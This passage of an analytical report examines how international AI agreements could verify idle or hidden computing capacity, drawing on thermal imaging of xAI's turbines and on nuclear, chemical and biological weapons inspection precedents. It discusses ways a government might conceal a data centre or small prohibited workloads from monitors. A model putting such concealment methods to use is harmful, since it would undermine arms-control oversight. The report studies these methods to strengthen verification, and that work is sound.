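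Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation from warm surfaces. The free thermal images from the Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres wide, which can merge a data hall with its car park. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published an image with 3.5-metre detail of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the heat of the chillers and transformers in the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The claim is plausible, but SatVu sells such images, and its announcement does not check the image against the site's metered electricity use.

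### The Memphis turbines

The best-documented use of thermal images at an AI site was at Colossus, xAI's data centre. xAI began running it before the grid could supply enough power and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. Photographs taken from an aeroplane for the Southern Environmental Law Center on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site.

The Law Center said the turbines needed an air-quality permit and that xAI had none. (The Federation of American Scientists says xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024.) Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said xAI had an application pending to run 15. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, adding that the others were in storage at the site. His reply appears in *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, a Guardian article reposted by e-mc2.gr.

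Local officials said that 15 turbines were running. Ordinary photographs could not test this claim, because a stored turbine and a running one can look the same from above. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) therefore released thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat. It compared the two figures in a statement of 8 May.

The images were strong evidence against the mayor's account. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so a few of the 33 might have shut down just before the flight. But if only 15 were in use, at least 18 supposedly stored machines were hot, which is hard to explain innocently. The images did not measure how much power the turbines produced, and they could not show how long the turbines ran before or after the flight.

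In defence of xAI, a webinar speaker quoted by Willison (2025) said the company needed no permits for the 35 turbines because temporary sources are exempt for up to 364 days. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, said in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that the site had begun drawing 150 megawatts from a new substation on 1 May, and that the turbines that had powered the first phase would leave within two months. It said about half of the operating turbines would stay for the second phase until another substation opened in the autumn.

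In July, Shelby County's health department approved 15 permanent turbines. The Law Center appealed on behalf of two groups, including the NAACP, which announced the appeal on 16 July (NAACP, 2025). The appeal also challenged the department's decisions on the turbines that had run without permits. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines only after it had its permit, which is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's timetable. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12 turbines, and the Federation of American Scientists took this as a sign that xAI was keeping to the limit.

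A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for its next data centre. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clarified on 15 January 2026 that such turbines need permits, according to DroneXL (2026). Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone footage described in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* showed at least 15 running. Mississippi's regulator said the turbines were portable and therefore exempt under state law, and the EPA referred permit questions back to the state. The NAACP sued, and Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that xAI added more turbines before the NAACP asked for an injunction.

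In both places the images quickly showed that machines were running, but the authorities still disagreed about whether this was allowed. A treaty that defined "operating" loosely would invite the same argument, and the resulting delay would count as response time in the timeliness test described earlier.

Treaty inspectors would also find data centres harder to photograph than turbines. A gas turbine stands in the open and emits exhaust at hundreds of degrees, while chips are indoors and their heat leaves the building as air or water that may be only slightly warmer than its surroundings. The cameras used at Memphis and Southaven were also close to the ground. A foreign government would have to rely on satellites, which produce much coarser images, or get the host's permission to fly.

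### One per cent of 140 megawatts

Thermal images could probably show that a large cluster had switched on, but small changes inside a busy site would be harder to detect. A data centre drawing 140 megawatts might hold about 117,000 H100s. If the host had kept 1% of them off and later switched them on for prohibited work, the load would rise by about 1.4 megawatts.

An estimate with an error of tens of megawatts could not reveal that change. Someone measuring the power line would have a better chance of detecting it, but the load also varies for ordinary reasons. Suppose the computing equipment uses 100 megawatts, and cooling and other losses take the remaining 40. If warmer weather raised those losses by 5%, the load would rise by 2 megawatts. Training also causes swings, because thousands of chips may pause together while they exchange results or recover from a fault.

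Averaging over time removes some of this noise. If the daily load varied at random by about 5 megawatts, the average over a hundred days would vary by only 0.5 megawatts, and a lasting rise of 1.4 megawatts might be visible. However, the effects of a hot summer or a gradual increase in customers don't average out. The host could also keep the total unchanged by cutting the power used for permitted work by 1.4 megawatts. If the chips were already busy and only changed jobs, there might be no rise.

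The harm from missing active chips depends on the size of the prohibited job. The 1,170 chips in this example would need nearly ten years to finish the job of 100 million chip-hours described in the first section, so missing them at one site would do little harm. If a host ran that many chips at each of a hundred such sites and could make them work together, it would finish in about five weeks without an obvious change at any site.

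*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a site's total computation from its electricity use, measured with devices on the grid or taken from grid data obtained by spies. The paper accepts that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Electricity use also reveals little about what the computation is for, because training a forbidden model and answering customers' questions can use the same amount of power. Changes in the load over time might give a clue, but batteries could smooth them out before they reached the grid. Colossus has 150 megawatts of batteries, installed to cope with power cuts and peaks in demand. Inspectors would need meters inside the site to measure total power accurately, and checks on the workload itself to find out what the chips are computing.

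### Cold, small and buried sites

A building that gives off almost no heat may be empty or full of unplugged chips, and its roof hides what is inside. This is a serious weakness for a treaty on idle capacity.

Images taken before a data centre's roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builder planned, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Finished cooling equipment suggests only that the owner expects to install chips. Epoch AI scales down its estimates for Horinger because about 76% of racks in the surrounding district were reportedly occupied. In Epoch AI's cost model, the building, land and power connections make up about a third of the price of a complete AI data centre, so an owner who cannot get chips can still have a hall that looks finished from above. Until someone goes inside, it is prudent to assume that a cold hall with working cooling equipment is full.

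Small sites may escape notice. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79%, and warns that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold many chips. Its searches usually begin with a news report, a company announcement or a permit. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading which county they were in and comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. A government hiding a cluster would try not to leave such leads, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even large data centres from images alone. Some sites also lack the usual signs. A building of Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

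Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden data centres because the heat is hard to mask. They also list ways to hide it, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data centre inside a power station. The water method could work well, since a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second would warm by only a third of a degree if 140 megawatts of heat mixed thoroughly into it. A camera might still detect a warm patch near the outlet, unless the host spread the discharge along the riverbed. A large power station may shed 1,000 megawatts of waste heat, and 10,000 hidden chips would add about 1% to that.

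*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as separate from checking known ones. It classes satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which for hidden sites include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. This ranking seems right for a small or buried site, since finding the people who built it may be easier than detecting its heat.

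## Keeping a shut nuclear plant shut

Inspectors inside a closed plant can learn far more than a satellite can show. They can check that the nuclear material is gone, watch workers disable the most important machines, and put seals and cameras on the rest. These measures are mainly meant to give other governments timely warning of a restart, and few of them would physically prevent one.

### From the last fuel to the last visit

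Inspectors start with the nuclear material. At a reactor, the operator ships the used fuel to a store in batches. According to Wagman, inspectors check the fuel, observe the transfers and usually install extra monitoring equipment to track the fuel to the store. They then confirm that none is left at the reactor. Checking that nothing is left is fairly easy with fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and harder at a plant that handled powders or liquids.

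Inspectors then turn to the list of essential equipment. At a reactor this might include the vessel that holds the core, the control rods and the machine that loads the fuel. At a centrifuge plant it might include the centrifuges, the pipes between them and the electrical converters that drive them at high speed. Disabling some of these parts gains much more time than disabling others, because they take longer to replace. An owner may be able to replace an ordinary pump in weeks, but a manufacturer has to build a reactor vessel to order.

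The operator removes or disables the equipment, for instance by cutting pipes or pouring in concrete, and inspectors confirm the result. Wagman says the reactor core goes last. Equipment that leaves the site intact could work in another plant, so inspectors also need to know where it went.

If the owner is preserving the plant, most of its equipment stays in place. Inspectors seal what they can, point cameras at the places where work would have to happen, and return at intervals. If they come every ninety days and collect the pictures only then, a host that starts work the day after a visit has almost ninety days before they find out. If visits are unannounced, the host cannot know how long it has. Even so, if a visit were equally likely on any day and came every ninety days on average, the host would have about a 70% chance of thirty undisturbed days. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation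 Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) includes both unannounced and short-notice visits among routine inspections. Equipment that transmits its data to the agency can cut the delay in detection to hours.

The IAEA may stop its routine inspections and design checks once the state has sent in its final design information and the agency has confirmed that the plant counts as decommissioned for safeguards purposes. Where the Additional Protocol is in force, inspectors can still ask to visit the plant to confirm that it remains decommissioned.

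### What a seal proves, and what a camera proves

The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal cap about the size of a large coin. An inspector threads a wire through something like a valve handle and locks both ends of the wire inside the cap. The inside of each cap has a unique pattern of scratches, which the agency has photographed. On a later visit, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the cap back to headquarters, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. Electronic seals send light around a loop of optical fibre and record the time whenever someone opens the loop.

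An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the door since an inspector sealed it. It doesn't show what was behind the door at the time, so the inspector has to check the contents before sealing the door. It also doesn't rule out a hole in the back wall. A thief or a careless forklift driver could have broken a seal, so inspectors who find a broken one have to check the contents again.

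A camera covers a wider area than a seal but can miss more, because it records only what is visible in its field of view when it takes each picture. If moving a fuel container takes at least thirty minutes, a picture every ten minutes should catch it, but a person carrying a small part could pass between two pictures. Cameras also can't see inside a crate. Inspectors often use both, with seals on the containers and a camera watching the room. The IAEA puts its cameras in boxes that reveal tampering and digitally signs the images, so that a host can't easily substitute old ones.

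Seals and cameras cannot physically stop a government from restarting its own plant. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras at Yongbyon, then expelled the inspectors. The equipment had still served its purpose, because the world knew at once that the freeze was over.

### Why a preserved plant needs more attention

The IAEA must spread a limited number of inspectors across many closed sites. Faucett and Finch (2022), in *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*, report that nearly a quarter of the nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards are not operating. They found no training course specifically on safeguards during decommissioning, even though the agency's work in this area is growing. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safeguards at Facilities that are Shutdown or Closed-Down*, a 2016 study from Brookhaven National Laboratory,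 examined whether the IAEA could safeguard such facilities more efficiently and redirect the effort saved.

The effort needed to safeguard a shut plant depends largely on what is left in it. Stern and Moran explain that safeguards change with the amount and location of the nuclear material and with the type and condition of the essential equipment. Faucett and Finch add that the effort falls as less material and equipment remain, and that inspectors shift from measuring material to checking whether anyone has altered the building and whether its equipment could still run.

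A preserved plant has lost its nuclear material but kept its equipment, so inspection can be reduced only partly. Inspectors have to keep checking the equipment, because a working pump that was switched off in March could be running in April. At a plant being dismantled, each visit can settle some question for good. Once inspectors have seen workers cut up a reactor vessel, they do not need to check the next year that it is still in pieces. They may need to visit more often for a while during the dismantling itself, when lorries are removing equipment every day.

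The Oak Ridge paper *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle* discusses whether a country's circumstances should influence the status that the IAEA gives a closed plant, and how a closure changes the agency's analysis of the routes by which that country could obtain material for a weapon. For instance, a closed plant that can extract plutonium is more worrying in a country with a large stock of used reactor fuel than in one with none. It seems better to let such circumstances decide how often inspectors visit and to base the status only on the plant's physical condition, because two governments can agree that a pipe has been cut even though they may never agree on whether one of them is trustworthy.

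### Thirteen thousand centrifuges in a hall

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal tested both storage and destruction. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It had about 19,000 centrifuges installed at its main enrichment plant at Natanz and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow. The deal let it keep 5,060 installed at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. Iran moved the other 13,000 or so to a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, and the agency confirmed this when the deal took effect in January 2016.

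Iran could take machines out of the hall to replace broken ones, so inspectors could not rely only on an intact seal on the main door. They also had to check that each withdrawal matched a failure. Inspectors can check such a store more easily by sampling machines at random. A cascade, a group of centrifuges connected so that each stage enriches the gas a little further, contained up to 174 machines. If Iran had secretly taken enough machines for three cascades, inspectors who asked to see 73 chosen at random from the full list would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it had taken only 20, they would have needed to check about 1,800 for the same chance.

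The deal also left some centrifuges idle in place at Fordow, where four of the six remaining cascades were to stay connected but unused. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its limits a year later. In November 2019 it started enriching uranium at Fordow again. IAEA inspectors still had access and reported this within days, so the monitoring worked even after Iran stopped observing the restriction.

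Destroying the surplus centrifuges would have slowed Iran's later expansion. Storing them instead was a political compromise, since the limits on centrifuge numbers were due to last about ten years and Iran wanted to keep what it had built. By June 2025 it had over 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades, more than before the deal, and many were newer, faster models.

### Concrete in the Arak reactor

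At Arak, Iran was building a reactor cooled and moderated with heavy water, a design well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The deal required Iran to remove the calandria, the large vessel that holds the fuel tubes, and fill its openings with concrete. Iran could keep the ruined vessel. Iran also agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would produce much less plutonium. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had removed the calandria and filled its openings.

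Filling the core vessel of Iran's Arak reactor with concrete was a stronger measure than storing centrifuges, because nobody can undo it by opening a door. But in January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of tubes before the concrete was poured. Tubes alone do not make a reactor vessel, and his remark may have been partly for a domestic audience that disliked the deal. If he was telling the truth, though, inspectors had confirmed that one set of essential parts was useless while another existed elsewhere. A list of essential equipment should therefore include spares.

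The reactor never ran. It was still under construction and contained no nuclear material when the June 2025 attacks damaged it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Inspectors had last visited on 14 May 2025.

### Cameras without pictures

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the remaining parts of the deal, along with the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's older safeguards agreement, but they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Those parts included rotors, which are the tubes that spin inside centrifuges, and bellows, which let a long rotor flex.

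At first the IAEA's cameras in the workshops kept recording. Under a temporary arrangement, Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over if the deal came back into force. The agency might then be able to reconstruct events, but it would get no warning in the meantime. In June 2021 apparent sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and Iran removed the four cameras there. One had been destroyed, and the agency never received its recording. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its governing board that confidence in the continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time", according to Crisis Group.

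In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

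### Why new cameras cannot fill the gap

In May 2023 Iran let the International Atomic Energy Agency put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan that made centrifuge rotors and bellows. The new footage could not show what had happened while the cameras were gone. If a workshop can make ten centrifuges a day and inspectors lose sight of it for 300 days, it might have made anywhere from zero to 3,000 machines. When the cameras return, inspectors can count every new machine exactly, but they have to add that count to a starting figure that could be wrong by 3,000, and later footage cannot reduce that error.

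Iran's stored recordings could fill the part of the gap before June 2022, if they are complete and Iran hands them over. For later periods, inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, production logs and interviews with staff. Much of this evidence would come from Iran, which would have had years to arrange it. Searching for undeclared centrifuges would establish only the minimum number Iran had made. A centrifuge is a tube that fits in a van, so the search would have no clear end.

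The IAEA regards the gap in its knowledge of Iran's uranium as urgent but does not call it permanent, probably because it had a good figure from just before the gap. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. If Iran showed inspectors the containers, they could measure the contents and compare the total with that estimate. This would still be hard after a bombing campaign, because some containers may have burst or be under rubble, and a shortfall of 20 kilograms could mean a spill or a theft.

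### After the strikes

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Before the attacks, inspectors had been working at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn them all for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but Iran terminated it in November.

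The table below shows how much the agency's knowledge now varies from one subject to another.

| Subject | Last checked | What the IAEA knows now |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges in the enrichment plants | Between 27 May and 11 June 2025 | Over 20,000 installed before the strikes; no count since |
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 | No reliable total and no access |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | Up to 12 June 2025 | An estimate for 13 June 2025; size and location since then unverified |
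| Arak reactor | 14 May 2025 | Damaged; not visited since |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Exact location unknown |
| Bushehr power station | October 2026 | Inspected |

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have no earlier record to continue, so they will have to start from scratch if Iran lets them in.

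Damage doesn't explain all of the lost access. By the agency's count, the June 2025 strikes spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities, and inspectors visited some of those 13 in the following months. Since the United States and Israel began new attacks on 28 February 2026, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which accounts for three of the 13.

Satellite images have filled some of the gap. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. In October Grossi said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to a later report in Asharq Al-Awsat. This is useful evidence about known buildings, but it gives little reassurance about centrifuges that Iran may have stored elsewhere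 before the strikes.

For a few weeks, a solution to the uranium problem looked possible. According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, in a Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. It provided for a final deal under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

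In its newest report, from November, the IAEA concludes that it cannot rule out the diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Tabnak rightly points out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any. The agency suggested gradual steps that would let inspectors return. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

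### The American and Russian plutonium reactors

The United States and Russia have used similar methods on each other without a breakdown on this scale. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so comprehensive safeguards do not apply to them. In 1997 they agreed to keep the reactors that had made plutonium for their weapons shut once they closed, and to allow each other's monitors to check. The agreement covers 14 American reactors and 13 Russian ones. Three of the Russian reactors were still running because they supplied heat and electricity to nearby towns. The United States helped pay for replacement power stations, and the last of the three reactors closed in 2010.

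Monitors have visited regularly and used seals where useful, but much of the assurance that the reactors will stay shut comes from the physical condition of many of them. At Hanford, in Washington state, contractors have "cocooned" seven old reactors by demolishing most of the surrounding buildings and enclosing the cores in steel and concrete, and another reactor is now a museum. Restarting any of them would require a large and conspicuous construction project.

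The comparison with Iran is a little unfair to the inspectors there. The United States and Russia both had far more plutonium than they needed when they signed, so neither had much reason to cheat, and their agreement has never faced the kind of pressure that broke the Iranian one. The present status of the US-Russian agreement is unclear. Relations have deteriorated badly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia has withdrawn from a separate agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium.

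If the visits have lapsed, the two sides could probably reconstruct the missing record. A reactor is too big to move, and running it would have produced heat that satellites could detect and radioactive products that inspectors could look for later. Monitors returning after five years could examine the same cut pipes and empty core as before. Iran's missing centrifuge record is much harder to reconstruct because it covers thousands of small machines that could be anywhere.

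## Judging chemical and biological plants that could change use

If inspectors find a reactor running when it should be shut down, they have found a breach. A fermentation plant that makes animal feed is expected to run, so its activity alone doesn't show a breach. Inspectors have to judge whether its tanks could grow a biological weapon, and then what its owner intends. Working data centres pose the same difficulty.

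The treaties define the weapons partly by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs its inspectors. The OPCW's official text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies a similar test. According to a United Nations document, its members asked a group of experts in 1991 to look for ways to determine whether a state held agents "of types and in quantities" that had no peaceful justification.

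Inspectors can measure quantities but not purpose. The chemical treaty reduces this problem with a permanent inspectorate and detailed rules about equipment, both of which the biological treaty lacks.

### Closing a chemical weapons plant

The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, part of the treaty's verification annex, sets the rules for plants that once made chemical weapons. The owner first declares the plant, including its specialised equipment and any spare parts. A similar duty would have covered the second set of reactor tubes that Iran said it had bought for Arak. The owner also declares how much the plant could make in a year, so a plant that has been idle for decades still counts at full capacity.

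The owner must close the plant within 90 days of joining the treaty. Workers disconnect the production equipment from its controls, power and other utilities. They bolt solid plates across the pipes so that nobody can add or remove chemicals, and they block road and rail routes for heavy transport. They also disable any safety equipment needed only for weapons production, so that restarting the plant would endanger its staff. The owner may make repairs for safety but may not replace process equipment, which makes it hard to keep a closed plant on standby.

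Inspectors arrive between 90 and 120 days after the treaty takes effect for the state. They check the inventory and fit seals and other devices that would reveal a restart or the removal of a declared item. After that they may inspect up to four times a year, normally with 48 hours' notice. That notice might give a host enough time to clean up the site, but not to restore a broken seal.

Closure is a temporary stage. The treaty gave the first members ten years to destroy the plants, including the buildings, that had made the most dangerous agents. They had to destroy them in steps measured by production capacity, so a state could not demolish several small plants first and keep one large plant until the end.

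Some states wanted to destroy their chemical weapons at former weapons plants. The treaty allowed this for up to ten years, provided that restarting weapons production at the converted plant would take at least as long as at a closed plant under maintenance. Treaty rules rarely address conversion time itself. Because this one sets a comparison rather than a number of days, inspectors and hosts had to work out for each plant which parts would take longest to restore.

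### What a converted plant may not keep

A state can also ask to permanently convert a former weapons plant to peaceful work, but only in "exceptional cases of compelling need". Its request must explain how the changes will prevent a "standby chemical weapons production capability". The treaty's other members decide whether to allow it.

The owner must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove every feature that distinguishes the buildings from those of an ordinary chemical plant. Ordinary tanks and pipes can stay. The converted plant may not make, process or use any chemical on the treaty's two most restrictive lists. It also needs special permission for other highly toxic chemicals, and for any work that requires special equipment to handle toxic or corrosive substances. Without these limits, an owner could keep corrosion-resistant equipment on the grounds that a new pesticide required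 it.

For ten years after the conversion, inspectors have the right to enter at any time, see every area and activity, and take samples. The state reports each year on what the plant does. After the ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council decides what checks should continue.

Libya used these rules at Rabta, a plant that it had described in the 1980s as a medicine factory while making mustard agent there. The deadline for conversions had passed by the time Libya joined the treaty in 2004, so the members amended the treaty to give late joiners up to six years to convert their plants. This let Libya plan to make medicines at Rabta. By the early 2020s, states had declared 97 chemical weapons plants, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23.

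These rules work well because they depend on a plant's physical condition, not on anyone's opinion of its owner. But the state keeps its chemists and their knowledge, so some latent capability survives even a complete conversion.

### How inspectors choose ordinary chemical plants

Most chemical plants have never made weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets their owners keep whatever equipment they like, though inspectors check a sample of the plants. The treaty divides the relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a fourth category for "other chemical production facilities", according to a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and close relatives with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers other high-risk chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes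 in bulk. A plant in the fourth category may make nothing on any list, but some have flexible equipment that could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

For Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW decides where and how often to inspect by weighing the danger of the chemical, the features of the site and the work done there. For Schedule 3 plants and the fourth category, a computer picks sites at random, with weights based on geography and what the OPCW knows about each site.

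These random inspections are capped in each country at three a year plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower, counting Schedule 3 and the fourth category together. A country with 100 sites could therefore receive eight visits a year, or about one per site every twelve years. A country with 1,000 sites could receive 20, or one per site every fifty years. The weights make inspections more likely at the most worrying sites, but a country with a large chemical industry would still have many rarely inspected sites where it could hide a violation.

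States declare a site in the fourth category if its output in the previous year exceeded 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for certain chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A large plant that stood idle all year would therefore drop off the list when its spare capacity was greatest. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but no state is known to have done so.

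### Soviet plants that waited for a war

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973 that looked like a civilian biotechnology group but received its money from the Ministry of Defence. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Many Biopreparat sites also made veterinary products and medicines for sale. Smithson notes that biological weapons plants have few distinctive features visible from outside, which limits the use of satellites, and that they are not much easier for inspectors to identify from inside.

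Some of these plants existed mainly to be ready for wartime production. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes six mothballed plants that would have produced biological agents on a large scale during the "special time", the planners' term for mobilisation for total war. One was at Stepnogorsk in northern Kazakhstan, where construction began in 1982, a few years after an anthrax leak killed about 70 people in the Russian city of Sverdlovsk. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the military plant responsible for the leak closed and that the authorities moved its production work to Stepnogorsk.

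A mothballed plant can still have many people working in it. Stepnogorsk had about 800 staff by 1991. They developed and tested production methods and made some vaccines and other civilian products, while the plant's full capacity stayed on standby in case of war.

Stepnogorsk stood behind a civilian biotechnology plant called Progress, which supplied it with heat, electricity and skilled workers. This would have made Stepnogorsk hard to judge from outside, because an analyst who saw power lines and commuting staff could have attributed them to the civilian plant.

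In 1989 the Soviet authorities decided to convert some of Stepnogorsk's production lines to civilian goods such as insulin, and to mothball the rest. The money ran out when the Soviet Union broke up, so the plan was never carried out. It would have produced the kind of plant that the Chemical Weapons Convention's conversion rules forbid, with lawful work in one part and a standby weapons line in another. The United States later paid to dismantle the weapons equipment.

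Two older Biopreparat plants, at Berdsk and Omutninsk in Russia, had a different design. They made civilian microbiological products in peacetime and could switch to weapons agents in an emergency, so they might have had no idle line for inspectors to find.

### Visits under the Trilateral Statement

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Under American and British pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited experts from both countries to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December.

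In September 1992 the three governments set more formal terms for the visits. Their joint statement, which appears in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel", subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The governments also promised working groups, including one to examine whether biological sites in the three countries had equipment or "excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose".

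American and British teams visited Berdsk and a veterinary institute at Pokrov in October 1993, and Omutninsk and a research institute at Obolensk in January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found large production lines in reinforced buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for machines that fill weapons. The containment (the sealed rooms and filtered air that keep microbes in) was also much stronger than the current work required.

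Excess capacity was probably the weakest of these signs in the Soviet case. Smithson describes how Soviet managers falsified production records to meet unrealistic targets, so a purely civilian factory could also have had far more equipment than its true output needed. Strong containment is more suspicious, although a cautious designer might have planned for more dangerous medical work. It is much harder to think of a civilian reason for building a vaccine plant to survive an attack, or for leaving space for a weapons-filling line.

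During the 1991 visits, Soviet officials had innocent explanations for most things. They said that the test chambers in Leningrad were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines there were for grinding salt. At Obolensk they kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine. At a virus institute in Siberia, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Any one of the innocent explanations might have been true, but together they were unconvincing, especially because the visitors could compare them with Pasechnik's account.

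The Soviet visitors of December 1991 used the same kind of reasoning against the United States. They saw old fermenters and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, which had been part of the weapons programme the US ended in 1969, and accused the Americans of keeping a mothballed capability. Russian experts later visited a plant at Vigo, Indiana, that the US had equipped during the Second World War to make and load anthrax weapons. The equipment was plainly from the 1940s and falling apart, and it had survived only because demolition was expensive. The plant's condition was better evidence of American intentions than its original purpose, because a government that wanted to keep Vigo in reserve would have maintained it.

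### Why the visits stopped

The governments never held a full round of visits to military sites, where the most serious Russian work had taken place. In 1994 they negotiated rules that limited each future visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives in advance. Russia also defined a site by its legal boundaries, so visitors could not enter a neighbouring building that belonged to another organisation. This was a serious restriction because a weapons plant might be next to a civilian one.

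A British minister told the UK Parliament that one working group had met twice, in London and Moscow, and that the governments had set up no separate groups on other subjects. The joint examination of excess capacity therefore never had its own group.

Russia's insistence on return visits also helped turn the American drug industry against biological inspections. Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally before the company would admit Russian visitors to two sites, one of them Vigo. The industry's hostility contributed to Washington's rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

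The trilateral process faded away as other business with Russia took priority. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about it and received no reply.

The two sides still disagree about what happened to the plants. Izvestiya's *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth* (1998) reported that General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had led the military side of the programme, personally supervised the destruction of its laboratories and production lines in 1992. The US State Department has since judged, in a compliance report that The Geopost quotes, that Russia's government "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said about the past but could not establish what Russia was doing at the military sites the visitors never entered.

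### Two opposite mistakes about Iraq

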